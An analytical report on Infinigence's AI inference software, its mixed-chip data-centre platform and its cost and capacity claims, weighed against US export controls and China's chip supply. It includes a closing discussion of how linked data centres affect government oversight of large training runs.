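These comparisons are now out of date, since the rival engines have changed many times. In 2025, Dai, Hong and colleagues introduced the group's successor engine in *FlashDecoding++Next*. It reuses the space for temporary results, which leaves 10 percent more room for the KV cache and so allows larger batches. On newer models such as Llama 3, the new engine's throughput averaged 1.25 times that of vLLM and 1.46 times that of TensorRT-LLM.

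Not all attention libraries use the fixed number in softmax. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes how FlashInfer, another library for fast attention, still keeps a running maximum and rescales earlier results when that maximum changes. This method works for any range of scores without a check or a fallback.

### Dividing the work between clusters

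Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they run on the same chip. A prompt of several hundred thousand tokens can delay answers to dozens of other users on that chip by several seconds, according to *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍* (Xinzhiyuan 新智元, 2026). Many operators therefore run the two phases on separate groups of chips. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) credits the DistServe system with formalising this approach and showing that it can serve many more requests within a set response time.

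The two groups can also use different types of chip, because prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory. This matters in China, where Nvidia's best chips are scarce. Others besides Infinigence mix chips this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (June 2026) that such systems were already in production.

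Two Chinese chip makers now promote their accelerators for prefill. In November 2026 Hygon and the software company Qingcheng Jizhi published a design that runs prefill on Hygon's chips and decode on high-end "B-series" cards, probably Nvidia's Blackwell. They report more than three times the performance of an equally expensive system with only high-end cards. Part of that advantage may come from the high prices of scarce cards.

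Moore Threads' *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026) makes a similar proposal. Its test assumes that 90 percent of each prompt is already in the cache, which leaves a tenth of the prefill work. That assumption may fit AI agents, which repeatedly send the same history, but not users who submit new documents.

Splitting prefill and decode between two chips works better when each chip has a different strength, and a weak prefill chip can cancel the benefit. *Cronus* (2025) considers pairs of GPUs in which one is worse at both arithmetic and memory. If the slower GPU does prefill, users wait longer for the first token, and requests with long prompts and short answers queue up. If it does decode, its small memory limits the batch size and leaves the faster GPU idle.

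The other difficulty is moving the KV cache. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) warns that the transfer can cancel the gains. The 2.1-gigabyte cache from the Llama 2 example takes less than a tenth of a second to move over a 200-gigabit link inside a data centre. It takes about 0.9 seconds at 19 gigabits a second, the actual speed of the Ethernet connection in Infinigence's training tests. Many newer models have smaller caches per token, but their prompts are often much longer.

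Infinigence's solution, announced in July 2026, has three stages: Prefill, RelayDecode and MainDecode. Leiphone reports that the design overlaps the transfer between clusters with other work to hide the delay. Judging by the name, a relay decoder close to the prefill chips probably starts the answer while the cache travels to the main decode cluster, which then takes over. NetEase's *“接力跑”盘活全国算力，PD分离终于破局* (网易, 2026) also likens the design to a relay race.

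If this reading is right, the handover itself takes little time. Suppose the relay produces 20 tokens a second. During the 0.9-second transfer it writes 18 tokens, which add about 9 megabytes to the cache. Sending this extra data takes about 4 milliseconds. The user sees the answer start almost a second earlier, and the main cluster still does most of the decoding.

In tests by Infinigence, the design cut the time to first token by 51.5 percent and the cost per token by 37.5 percent, as Zhang Zitong (张梓桐, 2026) reports in *无问芯穹发布PDD跨集群异构推理架构，单Token成本可降低37.5%*. Neither Zhang nor Leiphone names the model, the chips, the prompt length or the system used for comparison. If the comparison system was a two-stage split over the same slow link, the figures show that a relay helps distant clusters, but not that distant clusters cost less per token than one cluster running both phases. Xia, the chief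 executive, told Leiphone that the team was extending the method to larger systems and more types of chip, so the published figures may come from a small test.

### The tenfold and fortyfold claims

Infinigence also claims to have cut inference costs tenfold within a year. Ifeng Tech repeated the claim in October 2026, again without naming the models, the chips or the starting cost. The three-stage design accounts for a factor of 1.6. Even if that gain multiplied fully with FlashDecoding++Next's advantage over vLLM, the total would be only a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 5 would have to come from elsewhere.

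Much of a tenfold fall in cost could come from using more efficient models. Moving from a model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token to Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about 3. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 can halve the memory traffic. Combined with the factor of 2, these two changes would give a factor of about 13 in the best case. Competitors can make the same two changes, so a real tenfold fall would not show that Infinigence's software is much better than theirs.

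Having more users also lowers costs by allowing larger batches. Xia expects token costs to fall by another factor of more than ten within one to two years. He attributes this partly to models that use fewer of their parameters and to a larger supply of computing power, neither of which depends mainly on Infinigence.

The 40-fold rise in daily tokens between December 2025 and July 2026 averages about 69 percent a month. In early May, a headline in Zhang's newspaper gave the rise as 20-fold. If both figures start from December, the volume roughly doubled between May and July, so growth slowed.

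The starting volume was probably small. If the service had handled 1 percent of China's roughly 100 trillion daily tokens in December, it would have reached 40 trillion a day in July. That would be more than a quarter of the national total for March, which is hard to reconcile with the dominance of the three large clouds. A starting share of 0.1 percent would give 4 trillion a day, still a substantial business. Volume alone doesn't show how much the company earns, since providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, and even less for cached input.

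### FlightLLM and the planned processor

Infinigence has also tried to replace the GPU. *FlightLLM* (Dai, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) runs language models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It compresses the model by removing less important parameters, skipping parts of the attention calculation and storing the remaining parameters in an average of 3.5 bits. GPUs can't easily exploit such irregular compression because their circuits work best on uniform blocks of numbers. FlightLLM has circuits that skip the zeros left by removed parameters and unpack numbers of different lengths.

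FlightLLM also keeps temporary results on the chip during decode, which raised its use of the available memory bandwidth from about 36 to 66 percent. It shares instructions between prompts of similar length. Separate instructions for every length would have filled 1.67 terabytes, but sharing and other savings cut this to 3.25 gigabytes.

The team tested FlightLLM on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with one user at a time. On a real Xilinx U280 FPGA card, it produced about 4 times as many tokens per joule as an A100 and about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many per dollar of purchase price. The U280 was priced at about 8,000 dollars and the A100 at about 17,000, which means that the FPGA was about 30 percent slower and its cost advantage came from its lower price. The cost comparison leaves out electricity and the server that holds the card.

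The abstract also reports 1.2 times the A100's throughput on a newer FPGA, the VHK158. The FPGA's speed was simulated, and the A100 ran 8-bit software. With gpt-fast, a program released in November 2023 that used 4-bit parameters, the A100 produced 196.8 tokens a second, more than twice the simulated FPGA's 92.5. FlightLLM still used about a third as much energy per token as the A100.

Compression also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.7 to 10.2 for Llama 2 and from 11.0 to 13.0 for OPT on one standard text collection. The FPGA's advantage shrank as the batch grew, so the design suits a device with one user better than a data centre.

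Infinigence planned its own inference processor, the LPU (language processing unit), but does not appear to have brought one to market. It may still license its processor design to a chip maker, but its 2026 announcements don't mention any such deal.

### Megrez and the turn to robots

Another way to fit a model on a device is to make it smaller. Infinigence's first Megrez models had about 3 billion parameters. *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) covers a text model, Megrez-3B-Instruct, and Megrez-3B-Omni, which also accepts images and audio.

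*Megrez2 Technical Report*, published in July 2025, describes Megrez2-Preview, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router picks a few small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Normally every layer has its own experts, but in Megrez2 each group of three layers shares 64, and the router picks six of them for each layer. The model uses 3 billion parameters per token and stores 7.5 billion. Without sharing, it would have to store nearly three times as many. The router also picks experts one layer early, so a device with little memory can load them in advance.

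This design suits decode. At 4 bits per parameter, a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 67 tokens a second with Megrez2, compared with 24 for Qwen3-8B, which uses all of its 8.2 billion parameters. Infinigence's scores for the model are uneven:

| Test | Megrez2-Preview | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 91.7 | 68.2 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
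| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.2 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 81.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 74.4 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 88.0 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 77.0 |

Megrez2 beat all three Qwen models on C-Eval and MBPP but scored below even the smallest on GSM8K. It did well on competition problems but worse on school problems, which is odd, and the report doesn't explain why. The evaluation also includes only test scores, not speed or memory use on a phone or laptop, although the model was meant for such devices.

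The latest Megrez technical report is from July 2025, and the company's July and October 2026 announcements don't mention the models. Infinigence has also dropped its separate device line and now says it makes no models, so Megrez is probably no longer an active product, though the company doesn't appear to have announced its end. *Tying the Loop* (2026), by other researchers, also shares experts between neighbouring layers and calls Megrez2 the closest design to its own.

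The company's work on devices now centres on robots. It says its Mizar-Robo software cut a model's delay on the Thor robot computer from 500 to 70 milliseconds, Ifeng Tech reported in July 2026. A robot that waits for each result before starting the next calculation could then update its actions about 14 times a second instead of twice. Ifeng Tech doesn't name the model or describe the software used before the change, so the sevenfold gain may partly reflect a slow starting point.

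Infinigence also released version 0.3 of RLinf, software for training real robots by reinforcement learning. The company reports that robots connected and disconnected more than 1,000 times without interrupting training, and that nearly 100 robots together needed less than 2 gigabits a second of bandwidth. That is roughly 20 megabits a second each, which an ordinary broadband line can carry. Xia told Leiphone that robots are still some way from being a profitable business and that the company will control how fast it invests.

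### Choosing between the three

For an operator that already has accelerators, better software is the easiest way to start cutting costs because it needs no new hardware and leaves the model unchanged. Free engines such as vLLM already provide much of the benefit, so the operator should compare Infinigence's software with the current version of a free engine, using its own prompts and usual batch size.

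Dividing the work makes sense for a large service with long prompts, especially if it has some chips with fast arithmetic and others with fast memory. The service also needs enough steady traffic to keep both groups of chips busy. A small company is unlikely to have that much traffic, but it can buy tokens from a service that does.

A local model keeps data on the device, works without a connection and avoids network delay, a benefit that matters most for robots. Saving money is a weaker reason to run a model locally. At the invented price of 1.2 yuan per million tokens from the earlier example, a person who uses a million tokens a day would pay about 440 yuan a year, less than the price of most hardware that could run a good model. A device with one user also has to read the model's parameters again for every token, while a data centre shares each read among many users.

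## What the software adds to China's computing supply

Infinigence's software can get more work out of the chips already in China. The company doesn't make data-centre accelerators, so it can't increase the number of chips there, which depends on US export controls, Chinese import policy and the output of Chinese factories.

### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. It widened the controls a year later, and Nvidia sold China the H20, a slower chip that complied with them. The US halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, along with sales of AMD's MI308, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The US then announced a 15 percent fee on sales of both chips.

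In January 2026 the US began case-by-case reviews of applications to export the H200, a much faster Nvidia chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But in July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

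Beijing also restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and Kessler's testimony suggests that large shipments before that quarter were unlikely. Nvidia's figure is probably more reliable, since the company gave it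 to investors on an earnings call.

The latest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that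 already exceed the threshold in what they provide to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Infinigence is subject to US export controls on advanced chips because its headquarters are in Shanghai. Exporters already needed a licence to sell these chips to any company based in China. Infinigence doesn't appear to be on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for a much wider range of goods. Huawei, Moore Threads and Zhipu are on the list.

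The remote-access rule will probably affect Infinigence mainly through its customers, since its known sites are all in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of the firm's analysis. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. If some of that demand moves to China, platforms with spare capacity there will gain customers.

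### Why Chinese data centres have so many kinds of chip

An operator that has bought accelerators every year since 2021 could now have A100s from before the first controls, H20s from the periods when Nvidia could sell them, and several generations of Chinese chips. Restricted Nvidia chips have also continued to reach China, with a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts so far, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that is equivalent to a million H100s.

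Many companies make Chinese accelerators, and large buyers may spread their orders among them. Analysts expect ByteDance's growing spending to benefit several second-tier chip makers, with Iluvatar CoreX best placed, as Liu reports in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (2026). The shortage of high-end GPUs is also drawing investment into newer companies, and each one that succeeds adds another kind of chip to the mixture. Sunrise, one of these newer companies, raised 2 billion yuan in August 2026 at a valuation of about 20 billion, according to Caixin's *AI Chipmaker Sunrise Doubles Valuation After Raising 2 Billion Yuan* (2026).

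State policy on data centres creates more demand for pooling. In 2022 the government approved the "East Data, West Computing" plan, which concentrates data centres in eight hub regions and sends work from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and power. A centre in the west needs customers from elsewhere, and a platform can find them. In July 2025 Infinigence started a joint-operations programme with China's three main telecom companies, all state-owned, and more than 20 data-centre organisations, according to TMTPost's *Infinigence Unveils Next-Gen AI Infrastructure Suite* (2025). The later training run between Hami and Shenzhen follows the 2022 plan.

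The platform pools different kinds of chip, but it has to combine them in one job only when the job is too large for any available group of identical chips. Far fewer customers need such a combination than need somewhere to run a job.

### Chips, access and efficiency

The amount of AI work a country can do depends on how many chips it has, how many of them can work together on customers' jobs, and how much useful work each one does. Infinigence's software can improve only the last two.

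Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 1 petaflop. Customers can use 60 percent of them, because the rest are in centres that are too small or lack the right software. Those in use turn 30 percent of their peak speed into useful work, so the country gets 18,000 petaflops. If better software raises the share in use to 80 percent and the efficiency to 36 percent, the useful total rises to 28,800 petaflops, a gain of 60 percent. With the old software, the country would have needed 60,000 more accelerators to get the same gain.

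Software can therefore add as much computing power as a very large shipment of chips, but the gain has a limit. If customers used every accelerator at 50 percent of its peak speed, close to the best result in Infinigence's own tests, the total would be 50,000 petaflops. That is less than three times the starting amount, and further growth would require more or better chips.

A platform also adds less than its sales suggest if it only moves work between Chinese data centres. When a customer leaves one centre for a cheaper one on Infinigence's platform, the work fills capacity at the second but leaves capacity idle at the first. Measuring the platform's contribution would require figures for how many hours its partners' accelerators ran before and after the partners joined, and how much of the new work came from other Chinese centres. Infinigence doesn't appear to have published either.

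### What 37,000 petaflops means

Ifeng Tech's account of the company's October 2026 announcement doesn't give a number format for the 37,000 petaflops, and the equivalent number of H100s depends heavily on the format. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice the "dense" speed, which applies only when half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern.

| If the figure counts | Peak speed of one H100 (petaflops) | Equivalent number of H100s |
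|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations | 0.989 | About 37,400 |
| Dense 8-bit operations | 1.979 | About 18,700 |
| Sparse 8-bit operations | 3.958 | About 9,300 |

The calculations below use dense 16-bit operations, the most generous of these readings.

Infinigence "owns almost none of the hardware it sells", according to Nexithon Technologies' *Infinigence AI Pools 16 Chip Types Into One Machine* (2026), so it didn't add these chips to China's supply. The chips' owners or other platforms may also include them in their own totals, so adding up such figures could count some chips twice.

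The chips are also spread across many sites. Caixin's summary gave a total of 25,000 petaflops across 53 data centres for November 2025, an average of about 470 petaflops each, or fewer than 480 H100s. That is just over half of the 900 H100s needed for HETHUB's example training job. The reported total rose 48 percent in eleven months, from 25,000 to 37,000 petaflops, but the increase may come from existing data centres that joined the platform. The two figures may also count different things, because Caixin's summary refers to "managed" capacity and the later announcement refers to capacity within reach.

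Infinigence's whole platform is small compared with the largest American sites. On a rough estimate, it has about 3 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI put Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts in September. If all of that power went to Nvidia's GB200 racks, which use about 130 kilowatts for 72 chips, the site would have about 520,000 chips and a peak speed of about 1.3 million petaflops. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That would be about 90,000 petaflops, more than twice as much as Infinigence's platform.

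The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold to China in a single quarter would also have more than twice the platform's capacity.

### The argument that fragmentation is the main problem

Xia, the chief executive, told TMTPost in July 2025 that fragmented computing infrastructure was a core bottleneck for AI in China. He said that Infinigence had adapted its software to more than a dozen Chinese chips and improved their performance by 50 to 200 percent. If that were typical, tuning the software for 10,000 chips would add as much computing capacity as buying 5,000 to 20,000 more. TMTPost doesn't say what performance the gains were measured against, which is a serious omission because software moved to a new chip without tuning can be very slow. A gain of 200 percent over untuned software is plausible, but it can be made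 only once, and the chip's own maker may make it first.

Xia also argued that the return of the H20 would matter little in the long run. He said that sales would cause short-term fluctuations for Chinese chip makers, but that the H20 was already a cut-down chip. Its arithmetic is cut down, to about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, or 15 percent of the H100's speed. But it can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Decode depends mostly on memory speed, so the H20 was better at producing long answers than Xia's remark suggests.

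Events since then have largely supported the forecast, though for a different reason. Restrictions in both countries have made any American chip unreliable for long-term plans. Xia's company earns money by helping customers move to Chinese chips, so it benefits when they believe this. He told TMTPost that many users start on foreign chips and switch later, and that inference was moving quickly to Chinese accelerators while training still depended heavily on Nvidia.

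His most ambitious argument is that software companies can help improve the chips themselves. In the United States, he said, Nvidia knows what models are coming and OpenAI knows what chips are coming, and Infinigence wants to pass the same information between Chinese companies. If a chip maker learned early that new models needed more memory and less arithmetic, each chip of its next design might do more useful work. The benefit would take years to appear, and Infinigence hasn't named a chip that it changed in this way.

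### The argument that chips are the main problem

Software can't close the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2, an American site with about 14 times the capacity. If Horinger's chips did useful work at 35 percent of their peak speed, even perfect software would increase their output less than threefold. Linking 14 such sites would match Colossus 2 on paper, but China would first have to make the chips for them.

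Epoch AI identifies chip production as the main constraint on China's computing supply. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity. US sanctions block China's access to the advanced lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company Dongfang Suanxin hopes to work around this by redesigning its chips and stacking memory in three dimensions. Memory is especially important for inference, and software cannot make the memory itself faster.

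Efficiency is more valuable when chips are scarce. A developer that can't buy more accelerators at any price has no other way to get a quarter more tokens, and the same improvement cuts the electricity for each token by a fifth if the chips draw the same power. This is a good reason for an individual company to buy Infinigence's software, but a weaker reason to expect much change in the gap between China and the United States, because American companies can tune their software too. The gap narrows only if Chinese chips have more room for improvement, which they probably do, since developers have spent much longer tuning software for Nvidia's chips.

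### Will uniform clusters make mixing unnecessary?

Some Chinese developers can now use large groups of identical chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek has published the code, so other owners of these chips can use it without paying anyone to port the model. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for a training run. At about 0.78 petaflops each, those chips had a combined peak of about 6,400 petaflops, more than 13 times that of the average site on Infinigence's platform in November 2025.

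A developer that can get enough Ascend chips is clearly better off with a uniform cluster, which avoids the losses of mixing chips. Even an operator with two kinds of chip can often do better by running separate jobs on each, as HETHUB's results suggested.

But most developers aren't in China Telecom's position. Huawei's limited output leaves room for other chip makers, and operators will keep using older accelerators as long as they earn more than their electricity costs. Mixing chips may also remain useful for inference after it stops being useful for training, because one chip can be better at prefill and another at decode. DeepSeek's published code could even help Infinigence, whose platform includes Ascend chips.

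Which side is right depends largely on how many Ascend chips Huawei can make and who gets them. If output grows quickly, mixed training will probably remain a way to use up old chips, and Infinigence will have to compete on price and scheduling. If output stays low, customers will keep buying whatever chips they can get, and software that makes those chips work together will be worth more. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* similarly expect the November rule's effect to depend on enforcement and on domestic manufacturing capacity.

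### Export controls and oversight

Mixed-chip software weakens export controls by making the available alternatives more useful. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, so a customer who can move a model to an Ascend or Iluvatar chip in days loses less when Nvidia stops shipping. Shine's *Chinese AI firm to raise 500m yuan in latest financing round* presented Infinigence's platform in 2024 as an answer to this problem. The software also makes each restricted chip that still gets into China more useful. A few thousand fast Nvidia chips may be too few to run a large service on their own, but they can do the decoding while Chinese chips handle the prompts.

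Few analysts seem to think this makes the controls ineffective. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese model developers are suddenly in serious trouble because the US government is limiting their access to chips and American AI companies are acting against other methods the developers have relied on. If software could easily replace the missing chips, a rule about rented computing power would threaten these developers less.

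Linked data centres make it harder for governments to find out who is training large models. A very large site is easy to notice because it needs hundreds of megawatts of power, but a site with 480 H100s needs about 0.7 megawatts and could look like any other small data centre.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule covers access to controlled American technology, so it doesn't apply to a Chinese company's use of Chinese chips at home. By Infinigence's figures, the average site in November 2025 would have scored about 7.5 million units in dense 16-bit arithmetic, below the threshold of 12 million. Counted as linked, all 53 sites would have scored about 400 million, more than 30 times the threshold.

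Finding linked sites is harder than adding them up. The US rule depends on what exporters and data-centre operators know about their customers, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether regulators might count them together. US officials have no comparable access inside China. A Chinese regulator would have a much easier task, because a platform that schedules and bills for jobs has to record which accelerators each customer used. Infinigence does not appear to have published anything on AI safety.

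Public evidence suggests that developers are still far from being able to secretly train the most advanced models across many small sites. Infinigence has announced only one model size for its linked-cluster training, nearly 10 billion parameters, while China Telecom trained a model more than 28 times as large on one uniform cluster. Training across many sites is also less efficient, so a developer with access to one large site has little reason to split the work unless it wants to avoid attention.
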